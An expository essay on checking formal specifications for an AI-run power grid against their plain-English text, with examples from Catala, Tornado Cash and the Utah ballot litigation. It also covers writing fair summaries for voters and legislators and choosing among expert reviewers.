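### A theorem about ambiguity

Bastounis and colleagues also proved a limit on what any translation program can do. Suppose a textbook defines a number as the smallest n for which a certain equation has no solution in natural numbers. If the equation has a solution for every n, no such number exists, and a faithful translator should refuse to translate statements about it. Lean might still accept a translation, because its library defines the smallest element of an empty set of natural numbers as 0.

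They showed that no program can decide, for every equation with nine or more unknowns, whether such a number exists. This holds even for a program with an oracle for the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops. Definitions with more alternating layers of "for every" and "there is" lead to still harder problems, without limit. So no program can return a faithful translation or a correct refusal for every mathematical text.

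This rules out very little for a short specification. The theorem covers an infinite family of texts and a program that must always answer, whereas a grid specification is a single text with perhaps a few dozen definitions, and a translator who is unsure can ask the drafters what they meant. No calculation can determine whether "household" means a home or a meter, because that is a decision for people. Still, the theorem gives an organiser good reason to reject any product that promises to translate every specification faithfully, and to check the actual text instead.

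The default value of 0 is a more practical concern. Suppose a program uses smart meter readings to find each home's longest power cut. A meter that loses its connection in a blackout may send no readings, and the program may then record the longest cut as 0 hours, so the worst-hit homes would count as never having lost power.

### Turning law into code

Governments already translate laws into programs to calculate taxes and benefits. Catala is a programming language designed for this. A Catala file places each passage of a law above the code that implements it, so a lawyer and a programmer can compare them piece by piece. The language uses default logic, in which a general rule applies unless an exception overrides it, much as in a statute.

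*Catala* (2021) describes a program for the whole French family benefits calculation, set out in 27 articles of the social security code and various executive orders. The program was about 1,500 lines long, including the text of the law. When the researchers compared it with an existing program for the same benefits, they found a discrepancy.

*Règles, calcul et politique* (Merigoux, Alauzen and Slimani, 2022), a later study of French housing benefits, looked for choices that programmers had made without anyone noticing. These benefits cost about €18 billion a year and go to more than 5.5 million recipients. The agency that calculates them had published its main program, but the researchers found it unreadable and a newer program was secret, so they wrote their own. A lawyer and a programmer, writing the code together, turned 106 pages of law and regulations into 7,000 lines of code in up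 to two person-months.

They found that the programmers' choices had affected the application forms. One form asked for a date of conception, which is medical information, probably because this made the calculation easier. Another choice simplified the applicant's family situation in a way that could cause confusion. In a borderline case, the form favoured the applicant, possibly without anyone noticing. The published article, *Rules, Computation and Politics*, identifies three types of unnoticed choice: imprecision, simplification and "invisibilization".

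The law contained mistakes too. One order gave an amount as €459 instead of €59.47, and another lacked a table of parameters. The government corrected both in July 2022. Merigoux and colleagues consider such errors a normal part of writing rules, so an organiser should expect some in the English text of a specification as well as in the formula.

The ministries supervising the agency could do little about choices in the code because they had no access to it and lacked the expertise to inspect or reproduce it. If the agency said a rule was impossible to implement, officials rewrote the rule. Similarly, if the grid operator says it can't tell from its records how many homes share a meter, the regulator may redefine "household" to fit the records.

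### Independent double translation

The most useful check is to have two teams formalise the same English text independently. Software can then test whether their versions are logically equivalent by trying to prove each from the other. *StepFun-Formalizer* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a test of this kind to compare an AI's translation with one by human experts.

Applied to the grid specification, the check would probably expose a problem in "more than 100,000 households lose power for more than six hours". The two teams might write:

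- **Same homes:** there is a period of more than six hours, and a group of more than 100,000 households, such that every household in the group is without power at every moment of the period.
- **Any homes:** there is a period of more than six hours such that, at every moment of the period, there is a group of more than 100,000 households without power.

The only difference is the order of "there is a group" and "at every moment". Software could prove that every blackout under "same homes" also counts under "any homes", but not the reverse. Suppose the operator cuts off 360,000 households in three groups of 120,000, each for three hours in turn. This is a large blackout under "any homes", because 120,000 households are without power at any given time for nine hours, but not under "same homes", because no household loses power for longer than three hours.

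It is tempting to choose "any homes" as the stricter version because it counts more blackouts. But the specification limits the risk that the AI adds, and the present operators may use rotating cuts too. Here are two invented controllers, one of which relies on rotating cuts while the other avoids them:

| | Present operators | Controller with rotating cuts | Controller without them |
|---|---|---|---|
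| Yearly probability of a large blackout, "same homes" | 0.020 | 0.015 | 0.022 |
| Yearly probability of a large blackout, "any homes" | 0.025 | 0.030 | 0.022 |
| Added risk, "same homes" | | −0.005, passes | 0.002, fails |
| Added risk, "any homes" | | 0.005, fails | −0.003, passes |

Each wording allows the controller that the other forbids, so the teams need to compare their versions of the whole specification as well as the separate definitions. When they find a difference like this, the people who will approve the text should choose between the versions. Some may prefer that every home lose power for three hours rather than a third of the homes for nine.

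Double translation misses anything that both teams assume. Two engineers from the same power company may both take "household" to mean a meter. AI translators can share mistakes too. Wu and colleagues had one model translate each problem 16 times and selected a version from the largest group of equivalent answers. On one set of problems this raised accuracy from 35 to 46 per cent. The accuracy test rejects some correct translations because it uses only a simple search for a proof, but agreement among one model's translations is still weak evidence. The seminar participants wanted different AI models to cross-check one another. For the grid, one of the two teams should work for critics of the AI.

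### Searching for a case on which two versions differ

If software can't prove two versions are equivalent, they may differ, or the proof may be hard to find. The next step is to search for a case that one version allows and the other forbids, such as the rotating cuts.

Software can do much of the searching for examples. *CUTECat* (2024) presents a tool that tests Catala programs using concolic execution. The tool runs a program on one example, records the conditions that led to the result, and looks for another example that would take a different path. For a program that calculates benefits, this can produce applicants just above and just below an income limit. Running the same applicants through a second program would show where the two programs disagree.

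A search that finds no case where the versions differ proves that they agree only if it was exhaustive. The search will also miss any difference that depends on something neither version records, such as which homes share a meter. When there is only one formal text to compare with the English, a person has to decide how the English applies to each case.

### Translating back

In a third check, someone who hasn't seen the original English translates the whole formula into English. Another person, who hasn't seen the formula, turns that translation back into logic. Software then tests whether the new formula is equivalent to the original.

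For the grid, the first person might write, "The AI may raise the yearly probability of a large blackout by at most 0.1 per cent." This sounds right, but the next person could reasonably take it as a relative increase:

Pₘ(B with the AI) ≤ 1.001 × Pₘ(B with the AI doing nothing)

If the probability is 0.020 without the AI, the original formula allows up to 0.021, while the new one allows only 0.02002. An AI that raises it to 0.0205 would pass the original and fail the new one, so the equivalence test would fail and the translator could correct the text to "0.1 percentage points". Without the check, voters might have approved a limit that sounded fifty times stricter than the real one.

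Bastounis and colleagues point out that a back-translation can itself be unfaithful, so comparing it with the original text by eye does not establish that the formula is faithful. Translating it into logic again and comparing the two formulas helps, but two mistakes can still cancel out. This check also misses errors in the definition of any word that passes through unchanged. If everyone writes "household" and links it to the same definition, the formulas will match even if that definition counts meters instead of households. The translators should therefore write out every definition in full.

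AI can help with the comparison if people don't treat its approval as proof. When Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 about the two Navier–Stokes estimates, it took just over three minutes each time to describe how the paper and the Lean code differed. Experts can check a difference that an AI reports, but they learn much less when it reports none. According to Chechik and colleagues, a working group at the September 2025 seminar similarly wanted language models to generate and explain specifications but strongly rejected using them for verification.

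### Controlled language

Drafters can avoid some ambiguities by writing the plain text in a controlled language, a restricted form of English with a fixed vocabulary and grammar. Software converts each permitted sentence into logic by fixed rules, so each has exactly one formal meaning. The grid's drafters could ban "lose power for more than six hours" and require either "the same households are without power throughout" or "the number of households without power stays above 100,000 throughout".

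Simple sentence structure helps too. In an experiment with 181 participants that Shahar Maoz presented at the seminar, removing negations and using fewer logical operators were among the changes that most improved understanding of formulas. Drafters can often make such changes without altering a formula's meaning, and software can check that the two versions are equivalent.

A sentence with only one formal meaning may still mean something else to a voter. In temporal logic, for example, "A until B" implies that B will eventually happen. A controlled language that used "until" this way would mislead the public even while following its own rules. Controlled text therefore needs the same comprehension tests as any other version.

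### A public list of choices

The last check is a list, published with the specification, of every point at which the English was ambiguous and someone had to choose. Each entry should give the phrase, the readings that the drafters considered, the reading they chose, who chose it and why, and a case in which the choice matters. Drafters could follow Catala's example and put each entry next to the clause it concerns. For the grid, one might read:

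> **"More than 100,000 households lose power for more than six hours."** This could mean that the same households are without power the whole time, or only that the number without power stays above 100,000. We chose the first reading because long power cuts do more harm than short ones. Rotating three-hour cuts therefore never count, however many homes they affect. The regulator made this choice at the operator's request.

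The entry's last sentence may be the most useful to a voter, because it shows who wanted the looser treatment of rotating cuts. Critics can then dispute that choice while the text is still a draft.

A list of choices leaves out any that nobody noticed. The French programmers made some choices without knowing it, and outsiders found them only by rewriting the program from the law. The organiser should therefore add to the list every disagreement that emerges from double translation, the search for cases and back-translation.

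A long list can also hide the entries that matter. If 290 of its 300 entries concern rounding and file formats, few people will find the one about rotating cuts. The drafters should separate every choice that could change which controllers pass or who loses power, and ask the approvers to decide those.

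## Writing the summary that voters and legislators see

Engineers can check a full translation against the formula clause by clause, but they can't check a summary that way because it omits most of the clauses. The grid specification and its definitions might fill forty pages, while a voter may see eighty words on the ballot. Whoever chooses which parts to mention largely decides what the vote is about. Even if the summary is accurate, when it mentions only large blackouts, people will vote on large blackouts, and the weekly cuts to 90,000 households will pass as part of the same specification.

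### The Tornado Cash vote

In May 2023, voters at Tornado Cash, a service that hides the origin of cryptocurrency payments, approved computer code based on a false description. Holders of the service's token, TORN, govern it by voting on proposals. Each proposal has a written description and code that can run once voters approve it.

Neodyme's *How to Hack a DAO* explains how a proposer copied the code of an earlier proposal, proposal 16, and added a function that made it possible to replace the code later. The new proposal looked routine, with the stated purpose of penalising participants who cheated and a description that claimed the "same logic" as proposal 16.

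The proposal passed on 20 May. According to The Block's *Attacker uses malicious proposal to take over Tornado Cash governance* (2023), the proposer then used the extra function to acquire 1.2 million votes. There were about 700,000 legitimate votes, so the attacker had roughly 63 per cent of the total and could pass anything. The attacker took 483,000 tokens that voters had locked up to vote, and sold most of them. The token's price fell by almost half within a day. On 26 May a second proposal from the attacker passed, to hand control back. Fortune reported that the attacker had taken more than $1 million by then.

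Voters could have found the added function by comparing the new code with that of proposal 16, and a programmer could then have asked what it was for and whether the code could change after the vote. But Neodyme, a security firm, finds that voters in such organisations often skim proposals or copy others' votes, and that many lack the technical knowledge to do more. The words "same logic" also gave them a reason not to compare the code. Ronghui Gu, whose company audits this kind of code, told Fortune that independent audits of proposals were necessary but not yet standard practice, because they are expensive and slow down voting.

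A national vote has protections that Tornado Cash lacked. Named officials write the summary, months can pass before the text takes effect, and a court can stop it. *Be Careful What You Vote For* (DSHR's Blog, 2023) compares the case with Californian ballot measures, where people also read a description but vote on a legal text. It notes that a neutral analyst writes California's plain-language summary, while the Tornado Cash attacker wrote their own. Such a trick is therefore much less likely to succeed in a referendum on the grid.

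A summary is more likely to mislead by claiming that nothing has changed. Suppose the regulator asks parliament to approve a revised grid specification that "keeps the existing limits". Few members will reread a text they have already approved, even if a new definition of "household" has loosened those limits. Software can compare the two versions, so the organiser should publish every difference next to any claim that a text is unchanged.

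### Utah's Amendment D

Voters can also be misled about a text that anyone can read. In July 2024, Utah's Supreme Court ruled that the state legislature could not freely undo government reforms passed by initiative, a procedure that lets citizens propose and enact laws themselves. The legislature responded in August with Amendment D, which would have changed the state constitution to let legislators amend or repeal any citizen initiative. The ballot question was whether to "strengthen the initiative process" by prohibiting foreign influence and "clarifying the voters and legislative bodies' ability to amend laws".

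In *League of Women Voters of Utah v. Utah State Legislature*, the court unanimously held that this wording would mislead a reasonable voter. Writing for the court, Hagen (2024) explained that the ballot left out the main change, which was to remove limits on the legislature's power. The word "clarifying" implied that no such limits existed. The amendment also would not have changed voters' own ability to amend laws. According to the ballot, legislators would face new requirements to follow the intent of an initiative, but the constitution already contained stronger ones for government reforms. Amendment D would have replaced those with a statute that legislators could repeal at any time.

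The legislature argued that voters could read the full text on government websites, in the official pamphlet and at polling places. The judges accepted that voters may have to look elsewhere when a ballot is merely vague. In 1946 the same court had upheld a county ballot that offered only "Fence Yes" and "Fence No", since this was the only question and the county had published the ordinance. But when a ballot describes a measure wrongly, other sources can't make up for the error, because voters are entitled to trust the ballot. This reasoning is even stronger for a formal specification, because few citizens could use a published formula to correct a misleading summary of it, whereas most Utahns could at least have read Amendment D.

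Hagen also limited judges to asking whether a summary would mislead a reasonable voter, not whether someone could have written a better one. A summary of the grid specification could pass that test and still be poor.

### How much wording changes votes

Pennsylvania had a similar dispute in 2016, over a proposal to raise the retirement age for judges from 70 to 75. The question on the November ballot mentioned the new age but not the current one, so people could think they were introducing an age limit when they were relaxing it. In a poll that September, Franklin & Marshall College gave each participant one of three wordings at random. Yost, in *Ballot Initiatives*, reports the share of registered voters who said they would vote yes:

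| Wording | Yes |
|---|---|
| November ballot, without the current retirement age | 64% |
| Earlier official wording, planned for the May primary | 45% |
| The pollsters' version in everyday language | 37% |

The measure passed by only 51 to 49 per cent. Yost thinks the margin was so much narrower than in the poll because the media covered the dispute over the wording in the weeks before the vote. Even so, the measure would probably have failed with a clearer question.

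Other research suggests that wording matters less when people have other information. *Campaigns and the Mitigation of Framing Effects on Voting Behavior* used a natural experiment in California in which voters saw different wordings of the same measures. The wording affected results on a measure that attracted little attention, but its effect on Proposition 23, which had a vigorous campaign, was not statistically significant. A vote on the first AI to run a national grid would probably get plenty of coverage, but a vote on the fourth revision of the definitions in its specification might get none.

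Difficult language affects votes too. *Predicting Vote Choice and Election Outcomes from Ballot Wording* asked 240 registered voters to judge real ballot measures on which nobody had spent campaign money. They were more likely to support measures written in common words, and more likely to oppose or skip those with difficult ones. The laboratory majority matched the real result for 86 per cent of the measures. The paper supports the explanation that people treat ease of reading as information about the proposal. An organiser who simplifies a summary may therefore gain yes votes without improving anyone's understanding.

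### Why a readable summary can still mislead

American ballots are often hard to read. The titles of the 164 statewide measures in 2026 were written, on average, at a graduate-school reading level (Ballotpedia, *The Average 2026 Ballot Measure Is Written at a Graduate-School Reading Level*, 2026). Colorado's were the hardest, at a supposed "33rd-grade" level (Alvarez, *Colorado's ballot questions require a 33rd-grade reading level. Seriously*, 2026). That November, Coloradans voted on whether to require an eighth-grade level, or about age 13 (Paul, *Colorado voters will decide*, 2026).

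Such grades usually come from the Flesch–Kincaid formula:

grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

A 60-word sentence with an average of 1.7 syllables per word scores about grade 28. If the drafter splits it into three sentences of 20 words, the score drops to about 12, although the vocabulary is no easier. Ballotpedia's *Ballot measure readability scores, 2026* (2026) describes research by Shauna Reilly and Sean Richey on 1,211 measures, in which more voters skipped questions with worse scores. But the formula measures only the length of words and sentences. "The AI must not make big power cuts more likely" scores below fifth grade but is false, because the specification allows an increase of 0.001. A rule on reading levels is a useful minimum for the grid summary, but it can't replace a test of whether people predict concrete cases correctly.

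### What legislators read

Legislators have more time and help than voters, but they work from summaries too. In *Statutory Interpretation from the Inside*, Gluck and Bressman (2013) surveyed 137 staff members who draft laws for the US Congress. The staff reported that members tend to rely more on committee reports and other explanatory material than on the bill's text when deciding how to vote. This evidence is second-hand, but the staff work closely with the members. In the survey's second part, Bressman and Gluck found that staffing, structure and procedure strongly influence the details of a law.

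In the grid case, engineers would write the formula and ministry staff would probably write the explanatory note. Members of parliament might then vote based on a note whose author couldn't read the formula either. The engineers should therefore check every sentence of the note and sign it, and the note should include worked cases such as the weekly cuts. Before the debate, a committee could also ask critics of the AI to mark any sentence they consider misleading.

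### Probabilities in words

An official who thinks 0.001 will put people off may prefer to write that extra blackouts are "very unlikely". The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has long used such terms and defined them in a table, where "likely" means a probability of at least 66 per cent and "very unlikely" means at most 10 per cent.

*Probability judgments under ambiguity and conflict* describes a study by David Budescu and colleagues that tested, in 24 countries and 17 languages, whether the public reads the terms that way. Participants read eight sentences from an IPCC report, each with one probability term, and gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability the report's authors meant. Their estimates were closer to 50 per cent than the IPCC intended. People therefore tend to overestimate low probabilities expressed in words, so "very unlikely" could make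 the grid AI sound more dangerous than it is.

Readers also interpret "likely" differently. One person may take it to mean at least 50 per cent and another at least 75 per cent, according to *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*. Interpretation can also depend on how serious the outcome is, so the same word may suggest different probabilities for a blackout and a late bill.

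Verbal terms are also too coarse for a risk threshold. The IPCC's lowest category, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything up to 1 per cent. The grid's limit of 0.001 and a limit of 0.009 would both fall within it, so a government could make the limit nine times looser without changing the summary's wording.

Numbers help most when they are in the sentence itself. Budescu and colleagues found that readers' interpretations of terms such as "unlikely" came closer to what the IPCC meant when the numerical range appeared beside the term. A separate conversion table helped only slightly, according to *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, from the European Food Safety Authority. *Verbal probabilities* notes that many organisations still prefer words because they don't want to seem more precise than they are. That is a fair concern about a grid model, but a range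 such as "between 15 and 25 in 1,000" expresses the uncertainty better than "unlikely" does.

### Three summaries of the grid specification

Suppose the yearly chance of a large blackout is 0.020 with the present operators in every model, and that engineers expect the AI to save the average home €12 a year. Supporters might write:

> An AI may run the national grid only if a machine-checked proof shows that it adds no more than 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a large blackout. The limit must hold in every agreed model of the grid, including the most pessimistic. Engineers expect the AI to save the average home €12 a year.

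Opponents might write:

> This measure would let an AI raise the yearly risk of a large blackout by 5 per cent. It would set no limit on power cuts of six hours or less, however many homes they affect. An AI could cut off 90,000 homes for five hours every week without breaking the rules.

Both are accurate. No AI runs this grid today, so the measure's main effect is to let one start, but the supporters present it as a restriction on AI. They also leave out the shorter cuts. The opponents leave out the savings and whether the proposed AI would ever make the weekly cuts. "0.1 percentage points" and "5 per cent" describe the same change, from 20 in 1,000 to 21 in 1,000. The first sounds negligible, and some readers will take the second to mean that the risk rises from 2 to 7 per cent.

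A fairer version might read:

> **Should an AI take over the national grid from the present operators?** The chance of a large blackout each year is about 20 in 1,000 with the present operators and could be as high as 21 in 1,000 with the AI. These figures come from computer models, which may be wrong. In a large blackout, more than 100,000 homes lose power for more than six hours in a row. The rules do not limit smaller or shorter power cuts, so they would allow the AI to cut off 90,000 homes for five hours every week. The proposed AI did not do this in tests, but a later version could. Engineers expect the AI to save the average home €12 a year. **Yes** means the AI takes over in January. **No** means the present operators stay.

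This version starts with the decision and gives both risks out of the same 1,000, so readers don't have to work out a percentage of a percentage. It includes the strongest fact from each side. The last lines are there because Center for Civic Design's *Ballot questions are hard to understand* warns that voters may not know which answer matches what they want. For instance, a 2021 Texas measure proposed to prohibit a prohibition.

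Supporters could still complain that the weekly cuts get two sentences and the savings only one. Researchers cited by The Journalist's Resource concluded that no ballot title is entirely free of framing. The organiser can at least measure the effect by repeating the Pennsylvania experiment, showing each version to a random third of a sample. If support varies by 27 points, as it did there, many people are responding to the wording. The organiser should then choose the version whose readers best predict the test cases, regardless of its effect on the yes vote. The same test works for summaries drafted by AI.

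### Safeguards and their record

**Neutral drafters** are the obvious remedy, but politicians can replace them. Until early 2024, non-partisan lawyers on the Utah legislature's staff wrote the ballot titles for constitutional amendments. The legislature then gave the job to the leaders of its two chambers, who wrote the title for Amendment D. It also dropped the requirement that the analysis in the voter pamphlet be impartial. In California, the attorney general, an elected politician, writes the official titles. *Ballot Language Wars Reshape Major Referendums Before a Single Vote Is Cast*, an article on the conservative news site The Daily Signal, reports that a 2026 measure was first described as one that "establishes" extra identification requirements for voters. Attorney General Rob Bonta changed this to "prohibits citizens from voting unless they present government-issued identification".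 A judge upheld the change, and the measure's supporters appealed.

The type of drafter may affect how clear a summary is, but the evidence is slight. Ballotpedia (2025) found that state boards wrote the most readable ballot titles in 2025 and secretaries of state the least readable, though they were describing different measures. For the grid, the law that calls the vote should name the drafting body and forbid any change to that body before polling day.

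**Statements by both sides** let opponents point out what the official summary omits, and the Californian evidence suggests that a lively campaign weakens the effect of wording. But the statement against a measure has to come from real opponents. For Amendment D, the legislature suspended the normal procedure and let the presiding officer of the chamber that proposed the amendment choose who would write the arguments for and against it. Many measures attract no organised opposition. About 30 per cent of the statewide measures in 2018 had no campaign spending and did not concern an obviously moral or partisan issue. The grid's organisers should therefore let critics choose their own author, and should pay for the engineers the critics need. Some places also ask a panel of citizens to write a statement for voters.

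**Court review before the vote** has stopped some bad summaries. In August 2026, a Florida judge gave the state's attorney general ten days to revise the wording for a tax amendment, finding that the title "endorses" the amendment instead of stating its legal purpose (Pine Island Eagle, *Judge finds Amendment 3 ballot language misleading*, 2026). The same month, an Arizona judge found that Republican legislators had illegally slanted their description of a school voucher initiative (Fischer, *Judge: Lawmakers wrote illegally misleading summary of vouchers initiative*, 2026). Nine days later, Arizona's Supreme Court let a disputed description of election-law changes stand, over a dissent (Fischer, *Court OKs ballot description of proposed AZ election law changes*, 2026). Missouri's courts have ordered so many rewrites that Republicans accuse them of overstepping their role (Hancock, *Missouri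 courts keep rewriting 'unfair' ballot language*, 2026).

These cases show that judges will reject a clearly slanted summary, but they disagree about borderline ones and often have little time. Utah certified the wording of Amendment D on 3 September 2024, and the trial court ruled on 12 September, the day the printers needed the ballots. That was too late for a rewrite, so the amendment stayed on the printed ballots and officials did not count the votes. Utah's Supreme Court upheld the ruling, partly because the legislature had also not published the full text in newspapers for the two months that the state constitution required. A dispute about the grid would take longer, because the judges would need experts to explain the formula before they could compare the summary with it. The organiser should publish the summary at least six months before the vote.

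**A required list of omissions** has less precedent. The nearest is a 2000 ruling by Florida's Supreme Court that voters must be told when an amendment would take away or restrict a fundamental right. The plaintiffs in Utah asked for the same rule, but the judges declined, reasoning that their general test already covers any omission that would mislead a reasonable voter.

A formal specification needs the stricter rule, because readers can't find the omissions themselves. Even the fairer summary of the grid leaves out that rotating three-hour cuts never count, that blackouts the AI prevents can offset those it causes, and that a separate body chooses the models. The list should include every omission that could change who loses power or which controllers pass. Critics should be able to add any entry that is checked and found true. To keep the list short enough to read, the organiser could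 print the five entries that changed the most votes in testing and publish the rest separately.

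## Choosing and checking trusted intermediaries

Suppose an engineer who works for the grid operator tells voters that the list of omissions is complete. An engineer who works for a consumer group replies that the list leaves out offline smart meters, for which the measuring program records zero hours without power. Few voters can tell who is right by reading the definitions, so most have to decide which engineer to believe.

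### When people can learn from someone who knows more

In *The Democratic Dilemma* (1998), the political scientists Arthur Lupia and Mathew McCubbins call voters competent if they choose as they would with more information. A voter who follows good advice can therefore be competent without knowing any details. In one example, five rival initiatives on car insurance appeared on a Californian ballot, and poorly informed voters who knew the insurance industry's position voted much like well-informed ones.

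Lupia (2004) sets out the theory as a game in *Models from The Democratic Dilemma*. A speaker, who may lie, tells a listener that one option is better or worse than another. Without outside checks, the listener has reason to believe the speaker only if the listener thinks that they more likely than not share interests and that the speaker may know something.

A simplified version shows why. Suppose that both options are equally likely to be the better one. A knowledgeable speaker who shares the listener's interests tells the truth, a knowledgeable opponent lies, and an ignorant speaker is right half the time. Then:

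P(advice is right) = 0.5 + k × (c − 0.5)

Here k is the probability that the speaker knows the answer and c is the probability that the speaker and listener share interests. If k is 0.8 and c is 0.7, the advice is right 66 per cent of the time. If c is 0.5, the advice is no better than a coin toss, however likely the speaker is to know the answer.

Institutions can make advice more reliable when a speaker may not share the listener's interests. With verification, somebody may correct a false statement before the listener acts on it. If half of false statements are corrected, advice from a speaker with a 50 per cent chance of sharing the listener's interests is right 75 per cent of the time instead of 50. A penalty for lying deters speakers when it outweighs what they would gain from the lie. Requiring effort from speakers helps less directly, because a speaker who makes the effort to be heard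 reveals only that the outcome matters to them.

People act on their beliefs about a speaker, which can be wrong. In a survey experiment with 1,464 people, Lupia and McCubbins attributed an opinion on prison spending to one of two talk-show hosts. The opinion's influence depended on whether respondents thought the host knew the subject and usually agreed with them. A grid operator with a friendly spokesperson could create both impressions even if they were false.

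### Choosing between two reviewers who disagree

The philosopher Alvin Goldman asks how a layperson can choose between rival experts. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, lists five kinds of evidence, and voters could apply each of them to the dispute about smart meters:

- **The arguments.** Voters can't check the code, but they can notice whether each engineer answers the other's points. If the operator's engineer never explains what happens when a meter goes offline, that is some evidence for the critic. Goldman warns that quick, smooth replies may only show good coaching.
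- **Agreement from other experts.** This helps only if the others formed their views at least partly for themselves.
- **Ratings and credentials from other experts.** A degree in power engineering is weak evidence here, since people trained in temporal logic still misread short formulas.
- **Interests and biases.** Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of reports with non-profit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those that drug companies had paid for. The operator's engineer may hope for another contract, and the consumer group may raise more money when its members are alarmed.
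- **Track records.** Goldman thinks this may be the best source. Hardly anyone can predict an eclipse, but everyone can see whether it arrives on the day an astronomer named.

But using these clues well can take expertise. A voter who doesn't understand smart meters may not be able to tell an answer from an evasion. Goldman admits that laypeople often face daunting choices. Also, no reviewer yet has a track record with ratified specifications.

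Formal specifications make it much easier to settle disputes about whether a text permits a particular harm. A critic can write out a case, and anyone with the right software can check whether the formula allows it. The consumer group's engineer could submit the readings of a home that was without power for two days and show that the program counts zero hours of outage. No such short demonstration exists for the claim that a text has no loopholes. Voters should therefore ask critics for cases, and should give one confirmed case more weight than any number of assurances that the text is sound. Such cases don't help settle disputes about whether the world models describe the grid correctly.

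### Letting experts argue

Courts rely on opposing experts to expose each other's errors. Boudreau and McCubbins (2008), in *Nothing But the Truth?*, tested the idea with maths problems from a college entrance exam. Before each problem, two participants saw the correct answer and then recommended "a" or "b" to the rest. One adviser earned 50 cents for each listener who answered correctly, and the other earned 50 cents for each who answered incorrectly. Listeners knew this but not which adviser was which. They still did better than people who worked alone, although in theory they should have ignored both advisers. The gain came when both advisers told the truth, because listeners tended to trust an answer both gave.

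Fines for lying and a chance of verification often improved decisions further. A small fine could work as well as a large one, even though the smallest was $1 and a successful liar could typically earn $5.50. In another version, the advisers exchanged reasons for up to three rounds. They contradicted each other every time and were no more honest than before, but listeners who read the exchange chose better.

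Other experiments are less encouraging. In *Competition in the Courtroom*, Boudreau and McCubbins (2009) found that competing testimony alone does not bring unsophisticated people up to the level of sophisticated ones. Albertazzi, Ploner and Vaccari found that people decided no better with two informed advisers whose interests conflicted than with one. These results are compatible with the 2008 experiment, which compared two advisers with none.

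These advisers all knew the facts, but two engineers arguing about a grid may both be honestly mistaken. A televised debate is therefore a poor substitute for written reasons, written replies and a check on each factual claim.

### Whether anyone will read the text

Advice is useful only if some adviser has read the specification, and publishing an important text does not guarantee that anyone will read it. Initial coin offerings provide a test of whether anyone does. In these sales, companies raise money by selling digital tokens controlled by computer code. Buyers see promises in ordinary language, but the code determines which of them the system enforces automatically.

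*Coin-Operated Capitalism* (Cohney, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) compared issuers' promises with their code for 50 of the largest initial coin offerings of 2017, which together raised about $2.6 billion.

| What the researchers checked | Offerings concerned | Mismatches |
|---|---|---|
| A promise to limit the supply of tokens | 40 | 11 had no such limit in the code |
| A promise to destroy some tokens | 19 | 7 had no such rule in the code |
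| A promise to stop insiders selling early | 36 | 25 had no such rule in the code |
| A power to change the code after the sale | 12 | 8 did not disclose it |

Of the 49 offerings that the researchers could score, 35 had at least one mismatch. A rule missing from the code doesn't prove that a company broke its promise, since the company might keep it voluntarily or under an ordinary contract. Some buyers may have been gambling on the price without caring about the rules. But buyers with large sums at stake showed little sign of having checked the code. Tokens whose sellers promised to restrict insiders earned higher returns, but returns did not visibly differ by whether the code enforced the promise.

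The professionals did little better. Four of the five most popular English-language rating sites did not analyse the code at all, and the fifth gave it little attention. Some companies invited outsiders to audit their code, but Cohney and colleagues note that these audits looked for security flaws and not for whether the code kept the companies' promises. An organiser could make the same mistake by hiring a firm to look for bugs in the grid's verifier and then telling voters that experts had "checked the specification".

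This neglect may be partly economic. Suppose that a thorough review of the grid specification costs €200,000 and would reveal a flaw that costs each of ten million households €5. Fixing the flaw would save the households €50 million in total, but a single household that paid for the review would save only €5. Everyone can read the published specification, but almost nobody has a reason to, so the organiser has to pay people to read it.

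### How much extra reviewers add

Suppose the organiser hires three reviewers, each of whom misses a certain serious flaw 20 per cent of the time. If they work independently, the chance that all three miss it is:

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8 per cent

Now suppose that all three search for loopholes with the same software, and that one time in ten it has a fault that hides the flaw from everyone. The rest of the time they miss it independently, as before. The chance that all three miss it becomes:

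0.1 + 0.9 × 0.008 = 0.107, or 10.7 per cent

The faulty software also raises each reviewer's miss rate from 20 to 28 per cent, but that isn't the main reason all three miss the flaw. Even if the reviewers were good enough to keep their individual miss rates at 20 per cent while using the software, all three would still miss the flaw 10.1 per cent of the time.

Adding reviewers who use the same software barely helps. If three reviewers have a 10.7 per cent chance of all missing the flaw, a fourth with the same software lowers it to 10.1 per cent, and even a hundred could not bring it below 10 per cent. A fourth reviewer with different tools, who misses the flaw 20 per cent of the time, lowers it to 2.1 per cent.

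Three approvals are therefore much stronger evidence that the text is sound if the reviewers were independent than if they shared the software. A voter might at first think the text is equally likely to be sound or to contain this flaw. If reviewers always approve a sound text, three approvals reduce the chance of the flaw from 50 per cent to 0.8 per cent when the reviewers were independent, but only to 9.7 per cent when they shared the software.

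According to Goldman, once a voter knows that one expert believes a claim, a second expert's agreement adds evidence only if the second is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. A follower who would agree either way adds nothing, even if the follower is exactly as reliable as the first expert. A reviewer who agrees after trying hard to refute a colleague's report does add evidence, so complete independence isn't necessary. But three reviewers who learned the subject at the same power company, started from the operator's list of test cases or asked the same AI system to explain the formula may provide little more evidence than one.

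### Technical offices, auditors and rival groups

A **legislative technical office** works for the people who vote on the text. The US Congress had one, the Office of Technology Assessment, from 1972 to 1995. Its oversight board had six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, and its staff consulted outside experts and interested groups. Members of either party could complain about a slanted report, so the office had reason to be careful. But it depended on the majority's goodwill, and Congress closed it by withdrawing its budget. Such an office would suit the grid vote if it could hire logicians and its funding were secure until after the decision.

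Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that **independent auditors** verify leading AI developers' safety and security claims, with access to confidential material such as model internals, training processes and staff interviews. They define four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice. The second, their near-term goal for the most advanced companies, relies less on what a company says about itself. The top two are not yet feasible. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception.

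The main weakness is that auditors have a reason to please the clients who pay them. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties, companies to stop shopping for lenient auditors, and staff to wait before moving between auditors and the companies they audit. They also propose an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation. Several contributors work for organisations that assess AI systems and might gain from a market for audits, but the safeguards are still sensible. For the grid, an auditor could confirm that the operator runs the controller that the certificate covers, but an audit can't settle whether five-hour power cuts should count as harm.

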